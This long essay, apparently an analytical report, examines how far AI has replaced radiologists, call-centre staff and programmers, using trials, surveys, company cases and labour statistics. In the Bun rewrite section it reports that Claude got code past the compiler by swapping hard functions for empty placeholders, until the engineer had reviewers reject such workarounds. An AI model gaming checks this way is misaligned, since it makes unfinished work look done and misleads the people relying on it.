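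Christoph Herpfer, an economist at the University of Virginia whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, expects doctors to spend the time they save on the rest of their work. He compares them with accountants, who moved into advisory work once spreadsheets took over their calculations. This protects jobs only if the other work is worth paying for. A hospital with a long list of patients waiting for procedures can use a radiologist's extra hours, but an employer with no other work for its staff will presumably cut their hours or lay some of them off.

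AI also adds the task of checking its results. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, gives Knowable Magazine the example of an AI tool that finds 95% of the nodules in a lung scan, when radiologists find 90%. Although the tool finds more, a radiologist would still find some of the nodules it missed. Out of 1,000 nodules, the tool would miss 50. If radiologists found 90% of those, only five would remain undetected. This estimate is optimistic, since a nodule that is hard for AI to see may be hard for a person too.

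Checking also works badly when people defer to the AI. In one study described by Knowable Magazine, even experienced radiologists read mammograms much less accurately when the AI gave them a wrong answer. Sánchez cites a randomised trial in which doctors working through written cases scored 74% on their own and 76% with the help of GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in 2023. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. This is a single trial, and written cases leave out examining the patient and taking a history. Still, it suggests that a person working with AI won't necessarily do better than AI alone, and if the person adds nothing, checking is a poor reason to keep the job.

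### When the work gets cheaper

Even if AI makes each worker far more productive, employers may not need fewer workers, because customers may buy more. Hinton accepted this argument in June 2026. How far this argument holds depends on the price elasticity of demand, e, which is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one percent.

Suppose AI doubles what each worker produces. Suppose also that labour is the only cost, that wages don't change, and that competition forces firms to pass the whole saving on to their customers. The price then halves. If e is the same at every price, purchases grow by a factor of 2^e. Each worker makes twice as much as before, so the number of workers changes by a factor of

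2^e / 2 = 2^(e − 1)

| Elasticity (e) | Purchases | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | up 41% | down 29% |
| 1 | up 100% | no change |
| 1.5 | up 183% | up 41% |

The same technology can therefore shrink one occupation and enlarge another. Hinton now thinks health care belongs in the bottom half of this table and call centres nearer the top.

Relaxing these assumptions makes job losses more likely. If labour is only half of a business's costs, doubling output per worker cuts the price by a quarter and multiplies purchases by (4/3)^e, where e is the elasticity. At an elasticity of 1.5, purchases rise by 54% and 23% of the jobs go. Employment holds steady only if e is about 2.4. If the firm keeps the saving as profit, the price doesn't change and half of the jobs go, whatever the elasticity. Elasticity can also fall as the price does. A family that has been putting off a will might pay for one at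 half price, but a further price cut won't make it buy a second.

It isn't clear how much of the demand for radiologists has come from cheaper scans. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that radiologists' case loads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, and attributes some of this to AI tools that made imaging faster and cheaper. But the US population also aged over those years, and more people had health insurance. Patients with insurance rarely pay the full price of a scan, so a lower price may not lead them to get more scans. The cost of a scan also includes the scanner and the person who operates it, as well as the radiologist's reading, so the labour-only calculation is too optimistic.

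Radiology hasn't been a test of what happens when AI doubles a worker's output. One tool Quiroz-Gutierrez describes writes the conclusions section of a radiologist's report and saves close to an hour a shift. On an eight-hour shift, that raises output by about a seventh. Demand from an ageing population could easily absorb that increase, but it might not absorb a doubling over two or three years.

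### What does MIT's 11.7% measure?

Tapper was probably referring to the Iceberg Index score when he told CNN's viewers that AI "could replace" a tenth of American workers. The score measures an overlap in skills, not a number of jobs. It corresponds to $1.2 trillion in wages, which would be about $8,000 per person if divided evenly among the study's 151 million workers, whose pay averages $68,000. Tapper's claim amounts to combining these portions of pay into 17 or 18 million whole jobs.

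The elasticity formula shows roughly how different the two are. Suppose AI took over 11.7% of every worker's hours at no cost. Output per worker would rise by 13%. On the same assumptions as before, employment would fall by 6% at an elasticity of 0.5, stay the same at 1, and rise by 6% at 1.5. This is only an illustration, since an overlap in skills is not the same as hours of work that an employer can hand over to AI.

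The average does not show how exposure is distributed across occupations. The score might also be 11.7% if AI could do all of the work in a few large occupations and none elsewhere, and AI could then replace about a tenth of the workforce, measured by wages. Defending Tapper's version would require evidence that exposure is concentrated in this way, which the national score cannot provide.

### Licences and liability

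Some jobs survive because the law requires a person to do them. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurers in the United States, pay for the reading of a medical scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. It is also unclear who would be responsible if AI missed a diagnosis.

The forum post *Radiology automation does not generalize to other jobs* argues that these rules make radiology a poor guide to the rest of the economy. It reports that patients could not legally use any of ten randomly sampled AI radiology products without a professional. Only one product had its own billing code, and clinics could charge for it only in combination with human work. A hospital that replaced its radiologists would therefore lose much of its income from scans. Some insurers also refuse to cover malpractice by AI. Most workers have nothing like this protection. For example, dentists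 don't need licensed receptionists, and companies can use AI-written code without anyone signing a form.

The post also points out that the supply of radiologists is artificially limited, so if AI reduced demand for them, their pay would probably fall before their numbers did. Their pay has risen, which rules out the possibility that AI has been reducing demand while their numbers held steady. But this doesn't show that hospitals need radiologists for their skill, because the law itself creates demand for them. If every scan needs a physician's final reading, more scans mean more demand for physicians, even if AI could read the scans just as well.

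People disagree about whether the rules are holding back AI that is ready or the law requires a physician because AI is not ready. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, takes the first view. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* quotes him as saying that AI could replace "a great deal of radiologists" now, then argues that it is not ready to do so at any meaningful scale. Both may have an interest in the answer, since Katz has a budget to balance and AuntMinnie's readers are radiologists. A commenter on the forum post suggested that the law requires a physician because AI is not ready. The post's author accepted that these products are probably not clearly safe and effective enough for unsupervised use, but thought regulators set that bar very high.

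Legal protection for a job can last for decades, or end with one change to the payment rules. How long it lasts depends more on politics, where doctors are effective, than on what AI can do.

### How quickly do firms reorganise?

Many American firms and workers use AI, but few use it intensively. A quarter of American businesses use it, as do more than 60% of computing and publishing firms, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that in the third quarter, 53% of employees used AI at work at least a few times a year and 16% used it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting any effect on their operating profit was 37%, no higher than the year before.

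The questions in these surveys differ, so the percentages can't be compared directly. But a business can count as using AI when one person in the office drafts letters with it, and someone who uses AI a few times a year isn't using it to replace a colleague. According to Chicago Booth Review, people have adopted generative AI faster than they did the personal computer or the internet. Businesses have been slower to make the organisational changes that would turn that use into profit or fewer staff.

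Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect this lag to continue. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they accept that AI is transformative and that its capabilities will keep improving quickly. But they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on those capabilities. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on work that can be verified and its performance on open-ended work.

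AI might be slow to replace jobs because firms first have to fit it into the way they work. Suppose an insurer buys AI that can assess claims. The insurer still has to connect it to a records system from the 1990s, decide which claims a person should see, and settle who is responsible when the AI wrongly refuses one. Until that is done, the claims staff keep their jobs, even though the AI could do most of their work from the day it arrived.

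A serious objection is that the lag exists partly because AI isn't capable enough yet, and should shrink as agents improve. Earlier technology could do only one part of the work, so people had to reorganise the rest around it. An AI agent that can use the same software as an employee, read the same emails and ask questions when it isn't sure could take over the job much as a new hire would. The insurer wouldn't need to replace its old records system, because the agent would log in to it.

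The reply is probably right about agents that are good enough, but those of late 2026 don't seem to be. When Epoch AI tested the best models on its own staff's tasks, none of their output was good enough to use without revision. Even with a perfect agent, the insurer would still have to settle who is responsible for a refused claim. The lag may also differ between companies. A new insurer with no claims department could start with agents, and the old one might then have to reorganise quickly or lose its customers. Slow diffusion is a good reason to expect few jobs to disappear within a year of AI becoming able to do them, but a much weaker reason to expect the same over ten years.

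### When AI can do every task

All of this holds only if some task in the bundle is left for a person. If AI can do every task as well as the worker and for less money, no task is left as the bottleneck. Growing demand wouldn't help either, because a firm with more customers would buy more AI instead of hiring people. The elasticity formula would no longer apply, since it holds only when every unit of output takes some human labour. Only the law, the habits of firms, and customers who want to deal with a person would then protect the job.

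Herpfer's reassurance has the same limit, since he thinks most jobs are reasonably safe in the medium run as long as AI doesn't make a "quantum leap" to something like general human ability. Hinton expects AI to keep improving, and the trend in task lengths gives him some support. They disagree mostly about how soon AI will be able to do all the tasks in a job, and what happened to radiologists between 2016 and 2026 can't show who is right.

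AI can already do some narrow tasks entirely on its own. Sánchez describes a trial in which AI checked 900 people with diabetes for diabetic eye disease, with no specialist reviewing its answers. It found 87.2% of the cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of the people without the disease, which met the targets the trial had set with the FDA. This result doesn't threaten the occupation of eye specialist, which involves much more than this one check, but it could threaten a job that consisted only of the check.

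Employers also have some control over which tasks a job includes, and cheap AI gives them a reason to make jobs narrower. A hospital might send all of its routine scans to a separate reading service and keep a few radiologists for patients and procedures. The service's staff would then have the job that Hinton's student had, and AI could take over nearly all of it.

An occupation might survive even if beginners can no longer get into it. Jones argues that AI "may be eliminating the way in" by taking over the routine work on which beginners used to learn. That worry is reasonable, but the article offers no evidence that this has happened in radiology, and the growth in residency positions is evidence that it hasn't. Its authors also run training schemes for young people, so they have a stake in the answer. There is slightly better evidence for a related risk, that people who stay in a job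 to catch AI's mistakes could slowly get worse at catching them. In one colonoscopy study that Sánchez reviews, doctors found growths in 28.4% of patients before they had used AI, and in 22.4% when they worked without it after getting used to it. The study compared two periods and had no control group, so something else may have caused the drop.

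## Has AI replaced call centre workers?

Call centre workers have few of the protections that kept radiologists in work. Most don't need a licence, although those in the US who give customers information about finance or insurance may need one from their state. Each call is a separate piece of work that a company can hand to AI without reorganising the rest. Theirs is also the only occupation Hinton said AI could already replace. AI now handles many simple requests on its own, and some companies have cut staff because of it. But in mid-2026 call centres worldwide still employed about 95% as many people as at their 2023 peak.

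### How AI deals with a customer

Suppose a customer writes to a shop that her parcel hasn't arrived. An AI support agent first works out what she wants. It then looks up her account and order, finds the shop's policy on late parcels, and either answers her or takes an action such as sending a replacement. If the policy doesn't cover her case, or she is getting angry, it passes her to a person. On the phone, software also has to turn her speech into text and the reply into speech.

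*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a large experiment with such a system on Taobao, the main shopping site of the Chinese company Alibaba. In August 2024 Alibaba randomly divided 647 customer service workers into two groups. One group answered every chat themselves. The other supervised AI on the chats that Alibaba considered standard enough for it, about 6% of the total, and answered the rest themselves. Supervisors could take over from the AI at any time, and monitoring software alerted them when a chat was going wrong.

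The AI finished 35% of its chats, or about 2% of all chats, without a person stepping in. Customers in these chats were no more likely to come back with the same problem within a week than similar customers who had dealt with a person, but their satisfaction ratings were 0.86 points lower on a five-point scale. The comparison probably makes the AI look better than it is, since chats that never needed a person were presumably easier in ways the researchers couldn't account for.

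When a question was too hard for the AI, workers who took over got ratings as good as if they had handled the chat from the start. They did much worse when the software alerted them because the customer was already frustrated. Those chats took 41% longer than similar ones without AI, and ratings fell by 0.93 points. Workers also sent fewer messages in them, perhaps because they thought the customer could no longer be satisfied.

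The experiment is more than two years old, and AI has improved a lot since, so a current system could probably attempt far more than 6% of Taobao's chats. But most of the evidence on newer systems comes from surveys and companies' own statements, which are much less reliable than a randomised experiment.

### Half of the calls is not half of the work

Companies often report the share of contacts that AI resolves. This is usually larger than the share of work it saves, because AI gets the easy contacts.

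Suppose a call centre takes 1,000 calls a day. Half are easy and last four minutes, and half are hard and last 12, so the staff spend 8,000 minutes on the phone. If AI handles all the easy calls, it handles 50% of calls but saves only 2,000 minutes, or 25% of the work. Now suppose one in ten of those customers gets a wrong answer and rings back, and a person needs 12 minutes to sort out the problem. That adds 600 minutes, and the saving falls to 17.5%. The company may not be able to cut its staff by even that much, because a smaller team needs proportionally more spare capacity to keep waiting times the same.

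Something similar happened at Taobao. The AI finished 35% of the chats it attempted without human help, but the average length of all the chats it attempted fell by only 17%, because those it passed to people took longer than they would have without it. Across all chats, including those the AI never attempted, the average length fell by 3.2%. These figures don't translate directly into jobs, because each worker handled about three chats at once.

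### An early assistant

The best-known study of AI in customer service, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), tested an AI assistant that helped workers rather than replacing them. It followed 5,172 support agents, mostly in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by chat for a large American software company. The assistant used GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, to suggest replies that agents could send, edit or ignore.

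The company introduced the assistant gradually, mainly in the autumn and winter of 2020–21, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with agents who did not yet, while allowing for how well each had done before. With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more problems an hour. The least skilled gained 30%, whereas the best gained little and the quality of their conversations fell slightly. Agents with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience and no assistant. The AI's training gave extra weight to the chats of top performers, so it may have passed their methods on to beginners.

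Brynjolfsson and colleagues did not measure what happened to employment. If the number of problems had stayed the same, a 15% productivity gain would have let the company manage with 13% fewer agents (1 − 1/1.15 ≈ 0.13). AI could displace many call centre workers without layoffs, because companies could stop replacing agents who leave. The study cites an industry estimate that 60% of call centre agents leave each year, and at that rate a company that stops hiring loses 13% of its staff in under three months.

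These results are a poor guide to the AI of 2026, which is far more capable than GPT-3. The gain also depends on the type of work. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) tested an assistant at Alibaba, where chats are shorter and more standardised, and found that conversations improved but agents didn't resolve more problems.

### Klarna, Salesforce and others

Several companies say that AI has replaced support staff, or have cut jobs because they expected it to.

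| Company | Effect it attributed to AI or digital service | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Klarna, a Swedish payments company | Did the work of 700 agents in February 2024 and 853 by November 2025 | Resumed hiring people in May 2025 |
| Salesforce, an American software company | Handled millions of conversations | Cut support staff from about 9,000 to about 5,000 by August 2025 |
| Commonwealth Bank of Australia | Cut calls by 2,000 a week | Announced 45 job cuts in July 2025 and withdrew them in August |
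| Centrica, the owner of British Gas | Customers were moving to digital channels and AI | Announced 1,300 call centre job cuts in July 2026 |

Klarna's figures are estimates of how many people would otherwise have done the AI's work, and they depend heavily on how the company counts. According to Entrepreneur's *Here's How Klarna Has Cut Staff in Half*, the AI had 2.3 million conversations in its first month, or about 3,300 for each of the 700 agents. About a year later, OODA Loop quotes Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, as saying that it handled 1.3 million errands a month, the work of about 800 people, or about 1,600 each. The number of agents Klarna counted as replaced went up while the number of contacts went down, although one errand may take several conversations.

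Siemiatkowski denies that Klarna returned to hiring because its AI had failed, as many people concluded, and says the company is giving AI more work. In PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*, he says that customers should always be able to reach a person, and that he hoped the new remote workers would replace the few thousand human agents Klarna was outsourcing to. CX Dive (2025) reports that by November the AI had saved Klarna $60 million. Klarna's total staff also fell from 5,527 in 2022 to 2,907 in 2025, mostly because it didn't replace people who left, but these figures cover every department, not just customer service.

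Salesforce made the largest cut of the four, from 9,000 support jobs to 5,000. If its customers still get equally good service, which CX Dive does not establish, AI and the remaining staff are doing work that used to take 9,000 people. Salesforce sells the AI agents that it credits, so it has a reason to present the reduction as a success for them. The company also said it had stopped filling support vacancies and moved hundreds of employees to other departments, so the cut doesn't mean that it dismissed 4,000 people.

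Commonwealth Bank is a much smaller but clearer case. The bank introduced an AI voice bot and decided it no longer needed 45 of its customer service staff. Their union objected that calls were increasing, and that managers were offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. The bank then apologised, admitted that the jobs were not redundant, and let the staff keep them. It had based the cuts on what it expected AI to do.

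Centrica's 1,300 job cuts are the largest of these from 2026. The Emirati newspaper Al-Ittihad (2026) reports that the company cited customers' move to digital channels and preference for AI. A customer who submits a meter reading through an app isn't using AI in any meaningful sense, so it is unclear how many of the jobs AI is replacing.

None of these companies has shown that AI can run customer service without people. Salesforce still had thousands of support staff after its cuts, and Klarna promises customers that they can speak to a human. Hinton was right if he meant that AI could already handle enough calls for a company to need fewer people, but the evidence doesn't yet support him if he meant that it could do the whole job, including awkward calls.

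Some of the remaining jobs may also depend on what customers want rather than on what AI can do. In a Gartner survey of 3,566 customers in early 2026, half said AI made their dealings with companies easier, but 87% thought it essential to be able to reach a person (Davison, 2026, *If GenAI provides support, customers want access to a human*). This preference wouldn't protect many jobs if few customers used the option.

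### How many employers have cut staff?

Surveys are a better guide than famous cases to what the typical company has done. Gartner, a research and advisory firm, has surveyed customer service managers about AI and staffing several times. Gartner (2025) reported that, in October 2025, 20% of 321 managers said they had reduced the number of agents because of AI, while 55% said they were handling more customers with stable staffing. Outsource Accelerator's *AI not replacing customer service jobs* reports that 74% of the organisations were using AI in customer service, so most of those using it had not cut agents because of it.

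Gartner surveyed 275 managers in July and August 2026 and found that 21% had reduced staff because of AI. Samples this small could miss a real change of several percentage points in either direction, but they showed no sign of the surge that Hinton's prediction led many people to expect in 2026.

*AI's effect on customer service headcount* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the companies that did cut agents had 16.7% fewer on average after 18 months. Hiring freezes (45%) were much more common than forced reductions (20%). Because so many agents leave anyway, a freeze can shrink a call centre quickly, and counts of layoff announcements would miss it.

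In the same survey, 7% of managers had rehired people after earlier cuts and another 11% planned to. If the 7% all came from the 21% that had cut jobs because of AI, a third of those companies have already rehired some people. In February, Gartner (2026) predicted that half of such companies would rehire by 2027. *AI ROI falls short for customer service* (Gibson, 2026) reports that only 4% of organisations got the return they expected from AI.

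Larger cuts may be coming. Gartner's *Customer Service and Support Leaders Must Prioritize Blending Human Strengths with AI* (2025) found that more than 80% of organisations expected to reduce agent numbers. A later Gartner release (2026) found that 31% had made AI-related layoffs of frontline staff or planned to by March 2027. But managers' plans are weak evidence of future cuts, particularly as 91% of the managers told Gartner that executives were pressing them to adopt AI.

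### Employment in the United States, the Philippines and India

The United States had 2,666,000 customer service representatives in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Customer Service Representatives*. The bureau expects that number to fall by 5%, or 141,800, by 2035, while employment in all occupations grows by 3%. It attributes the decline to automation, including self-service systems and mobile apps.

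This projection looks cautious beside the bureau's own recent figures. Wagedex's *Customer Service Representatives* reports that the bureau's previous projection started from 2,814,000 jobs in 2024. That is 148,000 more than in 2025, a bigger difference than the loss the bureau now expects over the next ten years. Some of the difference may come from revisions to the data rather than real losses, so the figures don't establish a fall of exactly 5.3% in one year. Many of these people work in shops rather than call centres, and retail is the occupation's largest employer. The figures also stop at 2025, too early to test a prediction about 2026.

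Workers in the Philippines and India answer a large share of the calls that companies in rich countries send abroad. The Philippine outsourcing industry includes back-office work as well as call centres. Its trade association counted about 1.82 million workers in 2024 and expected about 1.9 million in 2025. The industry was still growing in August 2026, according to Human Resources Director's *AI was meant to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't* (2026).

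India's equivalent industry employs about 1.65 million people, but it has almost stopped growing. Reuters reported in October 2025, citing figures from the staffing firm TeamLease Digital, that the industry had added fewer than 17,000 workers in each of the previous two years. It had added 177,000 in 2021–22 and 130,000 in 2022–23.

*After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, by the employment data company Revelio Labs, provides the only worldwide count. By mid-2026 call centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. It had fallen year on year for eight quarters in a row, after no year-on-year falls between 2009 and 2024, and the latest fall was the steepest. Revelio relies heavily on online professional profiles, which many call centre workers don't have, so the direction of its figures is more reliable than the exact percentage.

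Growth in the Philippines can be consistent with this, because the Philippine figures include other office work and the country may be gaining calls that workers in richer countries used to take. Revelio Labs finds that the decline began in those richer countries.

Of the workers in middle-income countries who leave call centres for another kind of job, only 10.8% move into better-paid fields such as technical support or software. Half go to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money.

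### How much of the decline is due to AI?

Offshoring can explain falling employment in the United States, but not a worldwide fall, because a job that moves from Ohio to Manila stays in the global count. General economic weakness is also a poor explanation. Before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, call centre employment in middle-income countries rose and fell with other office work. Since then, other office work has kept growing, but call centre employment has not. The cause must be specific to call centres, but it need not be AI. For example, companies may have hired too many agents during the pandemic, when people were shopping online much more.

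Self-service websites and apps are harder to rule out. They were already taking simple requests away from call centres before 2023, yet employment kept rising, so they would have had to spread faster to cause the decline alone. It is also becoming harder to separate self-service from AI. *Customers prefer third-party GenAI that chatbots* (Gibson, 2026) reports that customers with a problem are about three times as likely to use an outside AI tool, such as ChatGPT, as the company's own chatbot. If someone fixes her router with ChatGPT's help, her broadband company gets one fewer call and may never know that AI was the reason.

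The timing suggests that AI wasn't the main cause of the decline at first. Employment peaked in December 2023, before Klarna launched its AI, and eight months later Taobao's AI finished only about 2% of chats without human help. AI is a more plausible cause of the steeper falls in 2025 and 2026.

A rough estimate from Gartner's 2026 survey is that AI removed about 3.5% of call centre jobs in 18 months. This assumes that the 21% of companies that cut agents because of AI, by an average of 16.7%, were of typical size (0.21 × 0.167 ≈ 0.035). The estimated loss is equal to two-thirds of the 5.3% global decline since the peak. The true share could be well below that if managers credited AI with cuts they would have made anyway, or if companies outside the survey cut less. It could be higher because the estimate leaves out the effect of calls that customers no longer make. If call centres would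 otherwise have grown along with other office work, AI may have reduced employment by more than the whole measured decline.

On this evidence AI has probably caused between a third and nearly all of the worldwide fall, or about 2% to 5% of call centre jobs. Even a rough estimate like this isn't possible for the American decline, because the official figures don't separate the effects of AI, offshoring and self-service.

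The research firm Forrester predicts that half of call centre workers could lose their jobs to AI by 2030, according to Lenta.ru's (2026) summary of a Bloomberg report. For that to happen, employment would have to fall by about 16% a year from 2026, whereas it has fallen by about 2% a year since its peak.

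## Do software projects need fewer people?

Based on his figures, Hinton expected AI to do months-long software projects by around 2030, and he thought such projects would then need very few people. In May 2026, one engineer supervised AI agents for 11 days and finished a project that he thinks would have taken three engineers a year.

Some long projects already need far fewer people, years before Hinton's date. But the clearest cases are rewrites of existing programs, which suit AI unusually well. Overall demand for software engineers has stalled rather than collapsed, and job losses have been mainly among young developers.

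### Two large rewrites

Bun is a tool for running programs written in JavaScript, the main programming language of the web. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language that leaves the programmer to release memory the program no longer needs. Forgetting to release it wastes memory, and releasing it twice can crash the program. Bun kept having bugs of both kinds. Rust releases most memory automatically and rejects many of these mistakes before the program runs.

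In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how he used Claude to move the whole program from Zig to Rust. He first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, then tried the method on three files. After that, up to 64 copies of Claude worked in parallel through all 1,448 files. For each file, one copy wrote the translation, two others looked for mistakes, and another corrected them. The reviewing copies saw the new code but not the reasoning behind it, so that reasoning could not bias them in the code's favor.

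None of this code worked at first. Rust's compiler, which checks code and turns it into a program, found about 16,000 errors, and the copies of Claude divided them up. The copies then ran Bun's tests and fixed the failures until every test passed. Sumner spent most of the 11 days reading the output and changing the instructions when something went wrong. At one point Claude got code past the compiler by replacing difficult functions with empty placeholders. Sumner told the reviewing copies to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours.

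GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting company, did something similar with the software that runs Copilot, its AI coding assistant. In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, Toub (2026) writes that a rewrite of this size "wasn't affordable before agents". He replaced one component at a time, so the team could keep releasing new versions.

| | Bun | GitHub's Copilot software |
|---|---|---|
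| Size | 535,496 lines of Zig | More than 800,000 lines of new Rust |
| Duration | 11 days | About 14.5 weeks |
| Staffing | One engineer | One lead engineer, for about three weeks of his time, and colleagues who helped |
| Cost of the AI | About $165,000 | About $120,000 |
| The engineer's estimate without AI | Three engineers for a year | A whole team for a year or two |

GitHub advertised its project as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents". Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, calls this true only in a narrow sense, because Toub's teammates reviewed the work and built the parts that connect the runtime to other programs. Nobody read all 800,000 lines. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) counts 128 batches of changes, an average of more than 6,000 lines per batch, which few people could check line by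 line.

Both engineers also had an interest in the result. Anthropic, which makes Claude, had bought Bun five months before the rewrite, and GitHub sells Copilot. Nobody can check their estimates of how long people would have taken.

The 11-day figure for Bun also excludes the work that came afterwards. The rewrite introduced 19 known faults, which the team fixed, and it went through 11 rounds of security review. Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, points out that on 27 July, more than ten weeks after Sumner had adopted the new code, Bun still had no official release based on it. Bun had gone 11 weeks without any release, when it normally had at least one a month. However, Anthropic had been shipping the new code inside its own coding tool since June, and Sumner says hardly anyone noticed the change.

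The saving looks large even with a generous allowance for this later work. Three engineers working on nothing but the rewrite from the start until 27 July would have put in a total of about eight and a half months of labour, roughly a quarter of the 36 months in Sumner's estimate.

Nobody seems to have lost a job because of either project. Sumner says Bun would never have spent a year rewriting the code by hand, because its engineers could not have fixed bugs or added features in the meantime. The realistic alternative was to stay with Zig and keep fixing the same kinds of bugs.

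### Why is copying a program easier than inventing one?

An agent that rewrites a program can check whether it has succeeded. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) explains that the old program serves as the specification for the new one, which should produce the same output when given the same input.

Bun was especially well prepared for this. It had about 60,000 tests, which made up to 1.4 million separate checks. Because the tests were written in a different language from Bun itself, they could run on both the Zig version and the Rust version. Each failing test gave Claude a precise problem to solve and a way to know when it had solved it. Within two days of the first full run, the number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23.

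Tests only cover what somebody thought to test. One of Bun's 19 faults came from a line of code that checked for an error and also added a file to a list. Rust leaves that kind of check out of the finished program to make it run faster, so the file was never added. The version developers use for testing kept the check, so it worked correctly. Engineer's Codex warns that agents are most likely to miss hidden behaviour like this in an old system.

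A new product often has no specification. Suppose a dentist wants software for booking appointments and has to decide whether a patient in pain can take a slot held for someone else. She may not know what she wants until her receptionist has tried two versions and disliked both. An agent can write each version in an hour, but no test can determine which one is right.

This difference is one of degree, however. OpenAI describes a product that three of its engineers built from an empty folder by directing Codex, its coding agent. After five months, it contained about a million lines of code. Line count is a poor measure of the product's value, since AI can easily write more code than a task needs. But the project was new, lasted months and needed very few people. It is probably the closest match so far to what Hinton described, although the three engineers still had to steer it.

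Old programs without good tests may be harder for AI than either. A Microsoft job advertisement set the goal of "1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code" for replacing the company's older software by 2030. Bun went faster than that in lines per day. But *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer* calls it dangerously naive to suggest that a few engineers could modernise a system of several million lines in months, and warns that board members in government and finance would love to believe it. A forty-year-old pension system may have few tests and nobody left who knows why it rounds some payments down. Somebody would have to find out what it is supposed to do before AI could rewrite it safely.

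### How much faster does AI make programmers?

The best evidence of how much AI helps with ordinary programming is a randomised trial, because a few spectacular projects can't show this. METR ran the best-known trial between February and June 2025. It involved 16 developers and 246 tasks, according to 3Blue1Brown's *METR*, a profile of the organisation. The developers were experienced and worked on open-source projects (software whose code is public) that they already knew well. They listed the tasks they wanted to do, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one.

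In one trial, tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The developers believed afterwards that AI had made them faster. The trial tested the tools of early 2025, before agents could do much on their own, but people still cite it as evidence that AI slows programmers down.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI (the interval runs from 38% less to 9% more). The new developers took 4% less time (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

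METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

Leaving out a few such tasks can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that each take 10 hours with or without AI, and a tenth task that takes 2 hours with AI and 20 without. AI cuts her total from 110 hours to 92, a saving of 16%. If she keeps the tenth task out of the trial, the measured saving is zero.

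Developers who used agents also found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they often started another while they waited. METR cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people from taking part.

METR then surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026. Their median estimate was that AI had made them three times as fast, but they thought it had raised the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2 times (METR, 2026). Both answers can be right, because people use AI for things they would not otherwise have bothered with. Sumner's rewrite took 11 working days of an engineer's time, about 70 times less than the 780 he estimated for doing it by hand. But he would not have paid for 780 days of work, so the rewrite was worth less to Bun than those days would have cost.

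The survey answers may well be too high. Looking back, respondents thought that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, midway through the trial in which developers believed they were faster but were slower. The survey respondents were different people with different jobs, and the question was about value rather than speed, but the trial result is still a good reason to discount their answers about 2026.

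The amount of code finished at AI companies suggests large gains. Anthropic reported that its contributors add eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. Their productivity has grown by less than that, because people do the most valuable work first and the extra code is worth less. In an estimate listed in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues from this figure that coding agents alone have more than doubled what Anthropic's researchers get done. His estimate depends on standard economic assumptions, and Anthropic's staff have better access to new models than almost anyone.

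The latest experiment avoids some of the problems of the second trial by giving everyone the same task. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published on 30 November, describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to speed up a program that trains an AI model. METR randomly assigned each person one of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

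Everyone in the pilot used AI, so it can't show how much AI helps overall. It does suggest that a few months of model progress can make a large difference to the people who use the models, at least on a task that a computer can score. Multiplying the 1.8 by the results of the earlier trials would be a mistake, because those trials covered much more varied work.

Even counting the survey, I think the evidence suggests only that AI now saves many programmers substantial time, and that the average gain is much smaller than the gain on rewrites.

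### Are employers hiring fewer programmers?

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics distinguishes software developers, who design and write programs, from computer programmers, who mostly turn designs into working code. It counted about 1.7 million developers in 2024, with median pay of about $133,000, and about 121,000 programmers, with median pay of about $99,000. It expected the number of developers to grow by about 16% by 2034 and the number of programmers to fall by 6%. The narrower job looks more vulnerable, as it did in radiology. But the number of programmers was falling long before AI could write code, and the 2024 figures are too early to show whether Hinton was right about 2026.

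Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reported in October that American listings for software jobs had risen by 15%, led by senior and AI-related roles, while employment of young developers had fallen by 20%. Listings could still be far below their peak after a 15% rise. If they had first halved, for example, the rise would recover only 15% of the loss.

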